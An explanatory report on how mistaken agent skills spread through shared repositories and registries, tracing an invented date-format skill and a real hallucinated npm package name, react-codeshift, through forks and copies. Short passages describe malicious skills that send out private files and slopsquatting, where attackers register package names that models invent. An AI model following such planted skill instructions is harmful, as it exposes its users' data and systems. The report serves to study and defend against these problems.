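# How faulty agent skills spread through shared repositories

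## What a portable agent skill is and how a mistaken one gets published

An AI agent is a language model that a program called a harness connects to tools, so that it can open files, run commands and search the web. Examples of harnesses include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the harness makes available to the model for one type of task, such as filling in PDF forms or reviewing a contract. Many harnesses now read the same kind of folder, so a skill that a person or agent wrote for a single job can end up with strangers who use other harnesses and models.

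Mistakes spread the same way. A person following an outdated software manual can notice that something is wrong and work around it. But Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Registry to Repository*, a study of how developers copy and maintain skills, that an agent reads the file and acts on it, even when the guidance is out of date.

### The parts of a skill

The one file that every skill must have is a text file named SKILL.md. Here is a short invented one, from a folder called bank-csv-import:

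```
---
name: bank-csv-import
description: Cleans CSV files exported from online banking and
  totals spending by month. Use when the user uploads a bank
  statement or asks about monthly spending.
compatibility: Requires Python 3
---

1. Run scripts/clean.py on the uploaded file.
2. Read every date as day/month/year.
3. Treat negative amounts as spending.
4. Write one row per month to summary.csv.

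If the column names look unusual, see references/banks.md.
```

The lines between the dashes are the frontmatter, a block of labelled fields. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires a name and a description. The name can have at most 64 characters and must match the folder's name. The description can have at most 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Everything below the second row of dashes is the body, where the author may write anything in any layout. A skill can also have a scripts folder with code for the agent to run, a references folder with documents to open when needed, and an assets folder for templates and data.

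The second step of the example contains a mistake. The skill was based on a British bank statement, where 03/04/2026 means 3 April, so it works every time for its author. On an American export, the same string means 4 March, and the skill would put that day's spending in the wrong month without any error message, because both readings are valid dates.

### What happens when an agent loads one

At the start of a session, the harness searches a few known folders, usually one inside the current project and one in the user's home directory, and collects the name and description of each skill there. It gives the model only this catalogue, which takes up roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill. When a request comes in, the model compares it with the catalogue and decides whether a skill fits. The Agent Skills guide for developers who add skills to a product notes that most implementations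 leave this to the model's judgement and have no keyword rule, though users can also call a skill by name. If the model picks a skill, it receives the full body and may then open the reference files or run the scripts.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a model that has a skill for PDFs and receives a request involving one. The model reads the skill's SKILL.md and then a second file about forms before starting on the request. It can also run the skill's Python script, which extracts form fields, without reading the code. This saves tokens, but it also means that an error in a script can affect the result without the model ever seeing the code that contains it.

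No step in this sequence tests whether the instructions are right. The skill is chosen by its description, which can be good even when the body is wrong. A warning in the frontmatter may also get lost. According to the Agent Skills guide, most harnesses with a dedicated loading tool strip the frontmatter before they pass on the body, so a line such as "Requires Python 3" may not reach the model when it is about to run the script. The guide also advises developers to exempt skill text from trimming in long conversations, because an agent that loses its instructions halfway performs worse with no visible error. This helps when the skill is sound, but with bank-csv-import it keeps the wrong date rule in place until the session ends.

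A skill grants no permissions, according to the *Skills Overview* in the documentation for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agent can use only the files, tools, secrets and network access in its environment. It is therefore limited to what the user has already allowed, which for a coding agent may be a great deal. Some products add an approval step. The code editor Zed prompts the user to allow or deny a skill when the agent invokes it, unless the skill came with the editor or the user has set a default. Such a prompt gives the user a chance to stop a skill that looks suspicious, but it is much less useful for catching a wrong date format, unless the user opens the file and knows how the bank writes dates.

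### Faulty, malicious and misapplied skills

A faulty skill has instructions that are wrong, out of date or unsuited to the tasks it claims to cover, though nobody meant any harm. A malicious skill is written to harm or exploit its user, for instance by sending private files to an outside server. The two need different defences. Anthropic warned at launch about malicious skills and recommended installing skills only from trusted sources, or else reading all the bundled files, paying attention to code dependencies and instructions that connect to outside networks. This kind of audit would find nothing suspicious in bank-csv-import, provided its script does only what the steps describe. To catch the error, the auditor would have to know what American bank exports look like or try the skill on one.

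A sound skill can also produce a wrong result when the agent loads it for the wrong task. Whether the skill is faulty or was misapplied depends on which tasks its description covers. If the description of bank-csv-import covered only statements from British banks, the date rule would be correct, and an agent that loaded the skill for an American file would be misapplying it. Because the description covers any bank statement, the skill itself is faulty. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, an announcement of testing tools for skill authors, treats the scope of a description as a matter of tuning, since one that is too broad triggers the skill when it shouldn't run and one that is too narrow never triggers it.

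A working skill can also become faulty without any change to its text. This can happen when a bank changes its export format, a software library drops a command, or a new model follows the same instruction differently. Anthropic gives the last of these as a reason to rerun tests whenever the model changes.

### From Voyager to a shared format

Agents were keeping their own procedures before the portable skill format existed. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, stored its skills as program code. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats Voyager as the standard example of selection because it kept its successful attempts and built executable skills from them. The library was mainly for Voyager's own later play, so a bad skill would have done little harm elsewhere.

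Anthropic introduced Agent Skills for its Claude products on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Other companies adopted it. OpenHands and Zed read skills, Salesforce lets developers write them in its coding assistant, and Google Cloud documents a registry, an index where users can find and install them. By August 2026 there was also a package format that bundles skills with connections to live services, which Kirschner (2026) presented in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*. Representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed the format, and products that can load these packages include VS Code, GitHub Copilot and Codex.

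The standard does not specify where on a computer skill folders go, but using a folder named .agents/skills has become a convention. Any harness that scans this folder picks up the skills that other harnesses put there, so a user who installs a skill for one agent may unintentionally give it to a second agent that runs on a different model.

### What the format leaves out

The specification defines six frontmatter fields. Besides the name and description, they are `license`, `compatibility` (the product, software or network access the skill needs), `allowed-tools` (an experimental list of tools the agent may use without asking) and `metadata` (a free list of labels and values). There is no field for the tests the author ran, the model used in them, or cases where the skill is known to fail.

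An author can record these things in the `metadata` field, which takes any label, or in the body, where Agent Skills recommends a passage on common edge cases. But without an agreed label, a harness or registry cannot look for them, and a reader cannot tell an untested skill from one whose author kept the test results elsewhere. The frontmatter record in Google Cloud's registry has the same gap, since it holds only the name, description, licence, compatibility and metadata.

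Skill authors rarely use even the optional fields that exist. Gao and colleagues found a compatibility entry in 4.0% of skills in the skills.sh registry and any metadata in 13.1%. Among skills in ordinary project repositories, the figures were 3.2% and 10.4%. The low compatibility figures prove little by themselves because, according to the specification, most skills do not need the field. An official validator checks that the frontmatter is valid and that the name follows the rules, and the frontmatter of bank-csv-import meets both requirements.

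### How an agent's mistake becomes a file

Suppose the British user asked an agent for monthly totals. The agent misread the dates, the user corrected it, and the second attempt was right. The user then asked the agent to save the method as a skill. Anthropic recommended this at launch, suggesting that users ask Claude to capture its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill. Because the conversation involved only one bank, the saved skill turned the user's correction, a fact about that bank, into a rule for every bank.

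The next step is to check the skill. The Agent Skills guide to evaluation suggests that authors start with two or three test prompts and run each one twice in a clean session, once with the skill and once without. The author then writes assertions about the output, such as "the file has one row per month". The verifier is the person or tool that marks each assertion as a pass or a fail. The simplest method in the guide is to have a language model do the marking, with scripts for whatever a script can check.

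If the author tests the bank skill this way, using files from the same user, the agent gets the monthly totals right with the skill and misreads the dates again without it. The gain is clear, and real for British statements, but the skill is still faulty, so the verifier's pass is a false positive. Marking the same outputs more carefully would not have caught the fault, because none of the test files was American. The guide calls for varied prompts and at least one edge case. It also calls for a human review at the end, because assertions "only check what you thought to write assertions for". But it presents two or three tests as a starting point, and nothing in the format will show whether a hurried author stopped there.

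*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports explicit marks of AI generation in 19,857 of 138,133 public skills, or 14.4%. The actual share is higher, since many generated files carry no mark, but it is unknown and hard to measure because a finished SKILL.md does not otherwise show how its author produced it. Schmid (2026), in *Practical Guide to Evaluating and Testing Agent Skills*, says that most skills are AI-generated and that almost nobody tests them. Both claims may well be true, but he gives no count for either.

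Zhang and colleagues suspect that many skills are in effect conversations that developers saved to disk after solving a problem with an agent. That would explain why local file paths, model names and installation notes appear together in files that are supposed to be general. They call this a hypothesis and did not compare the skills with chat transcripts to test it.

People write faulty skills too. *SoK* (2026), a review of agentic skills, says many production systems rely on human authors because validation is easy and accountability is clear. It lists OpenClaw's skills as partly self-generated and partly from the community, and verified by the user.

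### What a weak check does to a library

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of skill libraries that change over time, uses "admission" for the step at which a candidate skill enters the library. Some arithmetic with hypothetical figures shows how much depends on this step.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidate skills are faulty. If the check passes 95% of the 700 sound ones, 665 sound skills enter the library. The share of faulty skills in the library then depends on how many of the 300 the check also passes.

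| Share of faulty skills that pass | Faulty skills stored | All skills stored | Faulty share of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 725 | 8.3% |
| 60% | 180 | 845 | 21.3% |
| 95% | 285 | 950 | 30.0% |

If *p* is the faulty share of the candidates, *s* the share of sound skills that pass and *f* the share of faulty skills that pass, the faulty share of the library is *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*s*). For a given *p*, this depends only on the ratio of *f* to *s*. In the last row, the check passes both kinds equally often, so the library has the same faulty share as the candidates, even though every skill in it has passed.

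A stricter check can increase the share of faulty skills in the library. If it passes only half of the sound skills and still lets through 20% of the faulty ones, the faulty share rises from 8.3% to 14.6%. A second check helps only to the extent that it makes different errors from the first. Two independent checks at the rates in the first row would reduce the faulty share to about 1.9%. But if the same model runs the same tests again, it may well pass the same faulty skills, leaving the share near 8.3%. The same problem arises when an agent writes the skill, chooses the test files and marks the results, and the bank skill would pass however many times the agent repeated that process.

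The table counts files. If users mostly load a few popular skills, the share of tasks that go wrong could be far lower or far higher than the share of faulty files.

### Why the record of the check stays behind

Someone who downloads a skill would like to know *f* for the check it went through, or at least what the check was, but the download usually contains neither. Agent Skills recommends keeping the test cases in a folder named evals inside the skill and the results in a separate workspace next to it, so anyone who shares the skill folder leaves the results behind. The test cases are often left out as well. *Skill Packager*, a script in the PilotDeck project of the open-source group OpenBMB, skips the evals folder when it turns a skill folder into a single file for distribution, and so does the packaging code in FastSkill, a separate toolkit for managing skills. Anthropic advertises its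 testing tools with the line "Your evals and results stay with you."

There are decent reasons to leave the tests out. A user who only wants to run the skill doesn't need them, and in the bank example the test files are somebody's bank statements. But the recipient gets the same kind of file whether the author ran two hundred tests or none.

Some authors do publish their test cases, by putting the whole skill folder in a public repository. Apache Magpie's *Eval-driven development*, a guide for contributors to an open-source project, requires a suite of tests before release. But version 1.0 of the newer package format still leaves publisher identity, provenance and signatures, among other matters, to each product, according to Kirschner. Further details can be lost after publication. Gao and colleagues examined 188 skills that developers had altered while copying them into their own projects.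 In 33 of them, the fields on provenance and distribution had changed, and in some of these the new owner had removed the licence and the author's name.

### Three routes from one user to the next

The first route is installation from a registry, a public index where a user finds a skill and installs it with a command or a click. According to Gao and colleagues, skills.sh lists a skill only after a developer adds it with the site's command-line tool, whereas SkillsMP, which Zhou and colleagues put at over 700,000 skills, periodically scrapes public repositories. So a person who left bank-csv-import in a public repository for personal use may have published it without meaning to.

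Skills also spread when developers copy a skill folder from another project or a colleague and commit it to a repository. Most of the copies that Gao and colleagues could match to a registry skill were near-verbatim, so they probably kept any mistakes in the original. Anyone who clones the project gets the skill, and an agent working in that project may load it with no further installation. Agent Skills suggests that harnesses ask whether the user trusts the project before loading its skills, which helps protect against hostile repositories but does little about honest mistakes.

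The third route is the pooled library, which a system builds from the work of many users and shares with all of them. Li describes SkillClaw, a research system that uses the interactions of different OpenClaw users to revise a shared set of skills over successive rounds of deployment. If the early rounds drew mostly on British bank statements, an American user could receive the day-first rule in the next update without downloading or copying anything. Pooling could also expose the mistake once enough American users complained about their totals and the system traced the complaints to the second step of the skill.

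## One mistake traced from its source: the package that did not exist

On 14 January 2026 Charlie Eriksen registered the name react-codeshift on npm, the public registry of JavaScript code packages. Nobody had ever published a package under that name, yet 237 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub already contained instructions to run it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (2026), written for the security software company Aikido, Eriksen traces all 237 to one commit, a saved set of changes, in one repository.

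### An invented name among real ones

The commit dates from 17 October 2025, the day after Anthropic introduced Agent Skills. It added 47 skills to wshobson/agents, software engineer Seth Hobson's collection of add-ons for Claude Code. Eriksen describes the skills as LLM-generated and saw no sign of human review. He doesn't explain how he knows a model wrote them, but the claim is easy to believe because a single commit added all 47 one day after the launch.

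Two of the skills, react-modernization and dependency-upgrade, help with moving old code to newer versions of React, a library for building web pages. Programs called codemods can do part of this work by rewriting the source files automatically. Two real packages exist for it: jscodeshift, which runs codemods on any JavaScript, and react-codemod, which has ready-made ones for React. The skills told agents to run something else:

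```
npx react-codeshift --transform=react-codeshift/transforms/rename-unsafe-lifecycles.js ./src
```

The first word, npx, is a tool that runs a package and offers to download it if the computer doesn't have it. The second is a blend of the two real names, which Eriksen says a language model mixed up. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), a paper on attacks through skills, cites several studies in which models invented package names at "non-trivial rates" in various programming languages.

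The error is harder to see because much of the rest of the command is right. The codemod rename-unsafe-lifecycles.js is real and belongs to react-codemod. The correct name of the other package, jscodeshift, also appears in react-modernization, in the install instruction just before the command that calls react-codeshift.

### How the copies kept the error

About 100 of the 237 repositories were forks, GitHub's one-click copies of a repository, with the skill still at its original path. People who fork a collection of dozens of skills have little reason to open each file. One user put the skill into more than 30 of their own repositories, so the figure of 237 overstates how many people chose to adopt it. In a few copies, someone had moved the skill to a different folder, which doesn't change its text.

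Someone also translated the skill into Japanese and left the command unchanged, as a careful translator should, since translating a command would normally break it. In another copy, an editor, whether a person or an agent, replaced npx with bunx but kept the invented package name right next to it. The new command had the same problem, because bunx looks for packages in the same npm registry.

Eriksen calls the pattern "almost entirely direct forks", but the groups he gives numbers for total about 130, and he doesn't break down the remaining 100 or so. His total may also be too low. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 1,953 forks of *wshobson/agents* on 13 October 2025 and 2,961 on 26 January 2026. The original contained the false command for most of that time, so most of the thousand or so new forks should have included it. Eriksen searched GitHub for the command and doesn't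 explain why he found so few of them.

He also writes that the error reached no major repositories and no "high-star projects" (users star a repository to bookmark or recommend it). This can't be true of the repository where the error began, which had 17,647 stars four days before the commit and 26,914 by late January, so he may have meant only the copies. But a large collection also appears to have carried the error later. The collection antigravity-awesome-skills, by the GitHub user sickn33, has its own dependency-upgrade skill, and it had 21,568 stars on 8 March, according to oosmetrics' *sickn33/antigravity-awesome-skills* (2026).

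### Did agents run the command?

After registering the name, Eriksen published an empty package under it and tracked its downloads. There were about 74 on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. He attributes the first day's downloads to mirrors and security scanners, which fetch every new package. Their downloads normally drop to zero afterwards, he says, so he thinks the last 12 came from AI agents following the skills.

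That is a lot to conclude from 12 downloads. In a companion post, *npx Confusion* (2026), Eriksen puts scanner noise at 60 to 100 downloads per release and says that packages with fewer than about 100 in total are "likely all noise". The total for react-codeshift was 86. His argument therefore depends on the timing, but he gives no daily figures for a package that nobody refers to, which would show whether a few late downloads are unusual. And if someone did run the command, the download count doesn't show whether it was an agent or a person who pasted the line into a terminal.

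Agents may well account for some of the 12, since the skills tell them to run such commands. The log of a single agent session would be better evidence than the counter, but Eriksen doesn't provide one. He also says that agents accept npx's prompt to install a package, but he doesn't show one doing so. His employer sells protection against this type of threat, which is a reason to be careful with claims that only he supports. The copying is easier to confirm, because registries still display the copied files.

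The companion post has much better evidence that people run commands with wrong names. Eriksen and his colleagues registered 128 unclaimed package names that appeared in npx commands, and counted 121,539 downloads between July 2025 and January 2026. Three names accounted for 79% of the downloads. One of them, openapi-generator-cli, had 48,356 downloads. The real package is called @openapitools/openapi-generator-cli.

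Other honest mistakes traced through skill files, from the first commit to the copies, are hard to find. The closest parallel comes from ordinary documentation. In July 2025 Eriksen read instructions for MikroORM, a database library, that included running a package named mikro-orm-esm, which did not exist. A GitHub search later returned 80 results for the name, and the package was downloaded 314 times after Aikido claimed the name. So developers were already passing on wrong package names before the skill format existed.

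### Corrected at the origin, still wrong in copies

A listing of wshobson's *dependency-upgrade* from 9 January 2026 still has the false command, 84 days after the commit. Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), a security scan from 16 February, quotes a command that runs jscodeshift, so the false command was gone from the other skill by then. The corrected text in skills.sh's *dependency-upgrade* also runs jscodeshift, with a codemod from the real React collection. The January version mentioned seven supporting files, although the listing counted only one file in the folder. The corrected text no longer lists those seven, so whoever made the correction seems to have looked at more than the package name. Eriksen's post, whose download data end on 19 January, may have prompted the correction, but that is a guess from the dates.

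Anyone who installs the skills from the original source now gets working commands, but several copies were not corrected. In March 2026, the registry mdskills.ai was still offering sickn33's version, *dependency upgrade*, with the false command, and listed it as compatible with 15 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. In May, the command was still in *react-modernization* on skills.sh, a copy from the GitHub user HermeticOrmus. In July, the registry SkillsCat listed the same copy as last updated eight months earlier, before the correction. These examples show that a correction can fail to reach copies, but they are too few to show how often that happens.

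A fork gets changes from the original only when its owner brings them in, and the README of one fork, *Claude Code Plugins*, still lists 47 skills across 14 plugins. Owners of other copies may not know where to look for changes. The playbooks.com registry lists sickn33's *dependency-upgrade skill* as a presumed fork from a user called xfstudio and does not mention Hobson. *Awesome-omni-skills dependency-upgrade* takes its version from sickn33's collection, so a correction by Hobson would have to pass through sickn33 to reach it.

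*Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of what skills depend on, cites a discussion in which Claude Code users reported that people pass skills on as snapshots, without the source repository, path or version. Security scans did not make up for the missing history in this case. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *dependency-upgrade* (2026) rated sickn33's copy safe and did not mention the invented package, while Snyk gave the corrected react-modernization a medium-risk warning because it downloads code from the web when it runs.

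### Looking the name up

On the day of the commit, anyone could have caught the error in seconds by searching npm for react-codeshift. A program could run the same search for every skill in a registry. The main difficulty is finding the package names, because skills have no standard place to declare the packages they need. Jia and colleagues built a tool that extracts the names from the text and ran it on 1.43 million skills. When a skill only mentions a package in its prose, the tool checks the package registry for that exact name. It sets unmatched names aside because it is meant to map real dependencies, but a checker for faulty skills could report them to the skill's author.

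Running the command before 14 January would also have exposed the mistake, because npx would have stopped with a "404 Not Found" error, as it did when Eriksen tried mikro-orm-esm. Yet the command stayed in a popular repository for almost three months. Perhaps hardly anyone ran it, or perhaps agents got the error, switched to jscodeshift and finished the job, so their users had nothing to report to Hobson.

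Checking only whether the package exists stopped working when Eriksen registered the name. A search for react-codeshift now finds a package, and npx installs it without an error, although it is empty. Eriksen's placeholder is harmless, and he recorded no harm from the episode. But an attacker could have registered the name first and filled the package with malware. *Slopsquatting*, Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, describes this tactic for names that models invent. Eriksen therefore advises skill authors to check who published a package as well as whether it exists.

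### Errors with no name to look up

The dependency-upgrade skill has another fault, which the correction did not fix. The skill includes a short script meant to try out an upgrade and undo it if the project's tests fail. The script creates a new branch, a separate line of work in the version-control program git, and installs the new package there. If the tests fail, it switches back to the main branch, deletes the new branch and runs `npm install` to restore the old package.

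This doesn't work because the script commits the upgrade only if the tests pass, and git carries uncommitted changes along when it switches between two otherwise identical branches. If the tests fail, a user who started on the main branch ends up back there with the upgraded package list, and npm install reads that list and keeps the new version. The script also sets aside the user's unfinished edits at the start and never restores them, so the user has to know to retrieve them by hand.

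Every command in the script exists, so looking up names would find nothing wrong. To find the fault, someone would have to think of testing the failure case, then spend a few minutes running the script on a throwaway project whose tests fail. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a paper on a library of 163 skills for research, describes a rule that would partly help, which is that any skill with scripts must also have a test suite. The rule covers the 105 skills that have a scripts folder. In a skill made up only of instructions, the agent writes the code anew each time, so the author has no finished program to test. The faulty rollback script could be tested, but it is a code sample inside the instructions, so a rule about the scripts folder would miss it.

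Some of the skill's advice can't be tested in isolation either. It recommends upgrading TypeScript, the typed version of JavaScript, before React. Whether that order suits a project depends on its versions and other packages, so a developer would have to try it there to find out. The same is true of the day-first rule in bank-csv-import.

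## Repository histories: how skills are copied and whether corrections follow

Eriksen could follow react-codeshift across GitHub because nobody had used that name before. A wrong date rule has no unique name to search for, so tracing how such mistakes spread requires following whole files. Git makes this possible because it keeps every committed version of a file with its date. The history shows when a repository first had a skill and whether anyone changed it afterwards.

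### Half of the files are copies

In *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) counted 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026. The files contained 1,877,981 different texts, so 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies, counting one file in each identical group as the original. The share of files that match at least one other file is therefore higher.

GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the researchers split their search by file size until every range was small enough to retrieve in full. GitHub estimated about 349,000 matches, less than a tenth of what the researchers found. Their total is still a lower bound because it leaves out private repositories, and GitHub's search covers only each repository's default branch and includes a fork only if it has more stars than its parent. The rule on forks may be one reason Eriksen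 found so few forks of wshobson/agents.

Some of the copies in the total are not independent, since a developer who keeps the same skill in one folder for Claude Code and another for Codex adds two files to the count. The comparison also covers only SKILL.md, and the researchers collected the accompanying scripts for just one copy of each text. Two skills counted as identical could therefore have different versions of a script, one with a bug and one without.

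### Copies that no longer match exactly

Matching whole files also misses any copy that someone has edited, even slightly. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, give the example of slack-gif-creator, a 17,056-character skill that another user republished with one extra line of frontmatter assigning it a category. The copy would still contain any mistake in the original, but whole-file matching doesn't count the two files as duplicates.

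The researchers built a tool called SkillReuse to find related skills. It splits each skill into frontmatter, prose and code, measures how similar two skills are in each part and overall, and combines the results into a probability that the two are related. In a test on 150 related and 150 unrelated pairs, the tool found 139 of the related pairs and wrongly matched 7 of the unrelated ones.

They then ran it with a strict threshold on 137,470 skills from the SkillsMP registry. Only 14.6% were exact duplicates, but 66.8% had at least one close relative, and 95.3% of the related pairs had different authors. Large accounts that republish other people's skills explain only part of this. Without the ten biggest accounts, 56.1% of skills still had a relative.

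The share of exact duplicates in the SkillsMP sample is much lower than the 50.5% that Destefanis and colleagues found, but the two figures don't conflict. A copy counts as a duplicate only if another copy of the same skill is in the same collection, and the SkillsMP sample was less than a twentieth the size of theirs.

Two developers who write instructions for the same tool may independently use the same commands and much of the same wording, so similar text does not prove copying. Zhu and colleagues say that their matches may include such cases. A skill related to a faulty one may also lack the faulty part. The researchers started from 938 skills with security-relevant code, such as attack strings for testing websites, and found that only 16% of the links to related skills led to one with the same kind of code.

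They also ranked skills within families that share a name, and found that 67% of the 54,270 skills had a more complete relative. A relative counted as more complete if it scored at least as well on length, number of code blocks and amount of prose, and better on at least one of these. The ranking doesn't measure correctness, so a longer version of bank-csv-import with more examples would rank above the original even if it kept the day-first rule.

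### Reconstructing who copied from whom

In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the git histories of the files in the July collection to work out which repositories had a skill first, which a count made on a single day cannot show. The study covers skills that first appeared on or after 1 October 2025, in repositories that are not forks. Seddik counts an adoption each time a repository acquires a skill and dates it by the commit that added the file. There were 2,193,119 adoptions in the first ten months of the format.

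Git does not record where a new file came from, so Seddik infers the source from skills that arrive together. When a commit adds ten or more skill files, Seddik checks which ones already existed elsewhere and looks for a single repository that had at least half of them. Suppose a project adds 40 skills in one commit, 30 of them already exist on GitHub, and one collection had 24 of those 30 before the project did. The collection counts as the source of those 24, and the other 16 count as individual adoptions, with a date but no source.

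Seddik checked the results against 1,534 skill folders in which an installation program had recorded the source and date. The reconstructed date was within seven days of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases. The recorded source had the skill earlier in 99.1% of cases, but the method named that source in only 26.7%. Often several repositories had the skills first, and the method picks the one with the most of them. This is usually a large catalogue, even if the user installed from a smaller repository.

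The dates and the order of adoption are therefore fairly reliable, but the individual links are not. A major source in the study is a repository that had many skills before other people adopted them. Its owner may not have written those skills, and some adopters may have copied them from elsewhere.

### Whole catalogues move at once

Most repositories (64.2%) share no skills with any other repository. Among the rest, developers copy whole catalogues or large bundles far more often than they pick out a single skill. A faulty skill can therefore spread as part of a collection without anyone choosing it. The two skills that named react-codeshift, for example, were part of a set of 47.

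Catalogues that people have already copied attract more copying. Seddik modelled which earlier repository a bundle comes from and got a coefficient of 1.64 on the logarithm of past copies. If this is the natural logarithm, a source with twice as many past copies is about 3.1 times as likely to be chosen next, other things being equal (2 to the power of 1.64). The effect was weaker for individual skills, where doubling the number of adopters less than doubles the rate of new adoption.

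A few repositories are the source of almost all the copies that Seddik could trace, and star counts are a poor way to find them. Seddik ranked repositories using data from before 1 April 2026, then counted the copying that came afterwards. Ranking by past copies captured 4.0 times as much of the later copying as ranking by stars. Most of the top sources without any stars were ordinary software projects, so a reviewer who looked only at well-known skill collections would miss them.

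Of the 20 repositories that seemed to be the biggest sources in a single-day count, only 7 stayed in the top 20 when Seddik counted just the skills each repository had first. The other 13 were late adopters that shared many skills with other repositories.

### Why most skills are never copied onward

The skill web-design-guidelines reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copies, but most adoptions lead to no further copies. Seddik measures this unevenness with *k*, the dispersion value of the negative binomial distribution, which epidemiologists also use for diseases in which a few patients infect most of the others. The smaller *k* is, the more the copying depends on a few adoptions. For skills, *k* is 0.086.

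If *R* is the average number of onward copies per adoption, the chance that an adoption leads to none is:

P(no onward copy) = (1 + *R*/*k*)^(−*k*)

If we assume *R* = 0.5, then *R*/*k* is 5.81, and 6.81 to the power of −0.086 is about 0.85, so about 85% of adoptions would lead to no further copy. If every adoption were equally likely to produce the next copy, the number of onward copies would follow a Poisson distribution, and the share of adoptions with none would be e^(−0.5), or 61%.

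| Assumed average *R* | No onward copy at *k* = 0.086 | No onward copy under a Poisson distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 61% |
| 1 | 80% | 37% |

The result depends little on the assumed value of *R*. Each adoption has at most one source, so *R* cannot be above 1, and the share of adoptions that lead to no copies stays at 80% or more as long as the distribution fits. At *R* = 0.5, the adoptions that do lead to copies average about 3.3 onward copies each, compared with 1.3 under a Poisson distribution.

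A typical faulty skill in a public repository therefore probably doesn't spread any further. This is reassuring about most faults, but it makes random sampling a poor way to find the skills that will spread. If a reviewer checked 100 adoptions at random, about 85 would be copies that nobody was going to pass on.

### What adopters change

Someone who copies a faulty skill into their repository could still find and correct the mistake. Gao and colleagues studied what owners do with the skills they copy. They took skills with at least 20 installs from the skills.sh registry and searched for copies in ordinary projects, leaving out forks, skill collections and repositories with fewer than 10 stars. They matched copies to registry skills by name and amount of shared text, which gave 2,462 reused skills for software work.

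Developers had adopted 1,841 of the 2,462 skills (75%) almost word for word. As of 4 May 2026, they had made no local changes to 1,295 of the 2,462 (53%) after adopting them.

"Almost word for word" here means a similarity above 0.99, so an adopter could correct nearly 50 characters in a 5,000-character skill and still be counted. Someone who changed "day/month/year" to "month/day/year" in bank-csv-import might well be among the 1,841. Still, most of these people probably changed nothing of substance, because a small edit would help only if it fell on the faulty line.

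The researchers compared versions of 188 copied skills and 256 skills with no known source to see which parts people revise. Developers often rewrote the passages about when to use the skill (38.8% of the copied skills and 42.0% of the others) and about tools and scripts (30.3% and 36.1%). They changed instructions for handling failures in only 5.9% of the copied skills and 7.1% of the others, although half of a separate sample of 180 skills had such instructions. The broken rollback script in dependency-upgrade is also meant for handling failures, so its users would notice the fault only after an upgrade had failed.

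Skills also tend to grow. Among skills with no known source, additions outnumbered removals by 6.1 to 1, so an instruction that no longer applies is more likely to get new text beside it than to be removed. Among copied skills, additions and removals were nearly equal. These ratios exclude edits that replace existing text, and many corrections would be edits of that kind.

In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined 67,264 forks of six popular skill repositories. They treated about nine in ten as inactive because the last change came within five minutes of the fork's creation. In the rest, they found 1,126 sets of changes to existing skills.

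| Type of change | Share of the 1,126 sets |
|---|---|
| Packaging, names, descriptions and translation | 40.9% |
| Steps of the procedure | 40.8% |
| Rules for deciding what to do | 25.3% |
| Constraints and principles | 23.9% |
| Moves to another tool, version or programming language | 16.3% |
| Fixes to the instructions | 8.5% |

A set can fall under several categories. The low figure for fixes probably understates how often developers were dealing with a fault, because adding a missing step counts as a change to the procedure, and repairs to scripts have their own category. In 45.1% of the 277 groups of commit messages checked by hand, the developer gave a problem with the skill as a reason for the change. The problem could be a bug or a limitation that mattered only in the developer's own project. One repository, obra/superpowers, supplied 61.6% of all the sets, so the percentages mostly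 describe what its users do.

A fix in a fork helps other users only if it gets back to the original. Seddik cites earlier research which found that people who fork software send few of their changes back. A faulty skill's author may therefore never hear that several adopters have already corrected it.

Adopters can also introduce problems, but most of the risks found in their additions were already in the skill they copied. Wu and colleagues found that 18.6% of the sets added text that matched a security-sensitive pattern, such as a reference to a file of passwords or a request to an outside server. They treat a match as a reason for review, since an ordinary instruction may contain the same words. Seddik compared the added lines with the exact version that each adopter had copied and found that most replaced content of the same kind.

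Even an unchanged copy can cause errors. Seddik found that a third of the copies between agent-specific folders now go from one agent's folder to another's. Many skills in another agent's folder still refer to tools that exist only in Claude Code, so instructions that were right in the original are wrong in the copy. Seddik checked 56 such cases by hand and confirmed them all. Some adopters do adapt what they copy, and in the sample from Gao and colleagues, 12.2% of the copied skills had been changed to suit a new platform.

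### How often copies follow their source

When the author of a faulty skill corrects it, existing copies may stay faulty. Seddik puts the follow rate, the share of copies that adopt a later edit made at their source, at 20.9%. Without the repository histories, researchers would have underestimated this rate by a factor of 3.3, because an updated copy looks the same as a new copy of the latest version.

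A stricter measure is whether all copies of a skill change together. Seddik grouped the repositories that had the same version of a skill in a given week, and counted a change as consistent if every one of them moved to the same next version. This was true of 11.1% of changes. The other 88.9% may still have reached some of the repositories, because a single outdated copy was enough to make a change inconsistent. The odds of a consistent change were 3.32 times as high when all the copies had one owner. Groups with several owners almost never changed consistently.

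The figures from Gao and colleagues allow a second estimate. Of the 1,295 copies that nobody changed locally, 40.2%, or about 521, had a source that changed after the copying, so they missed at least one update. Another 689 copies had both a local change and a changed source, and 429 of these (62.3%) had diverged from the new source text. The other 260 matched it, which is 21% of the about 1,210 copies whose source had changed.

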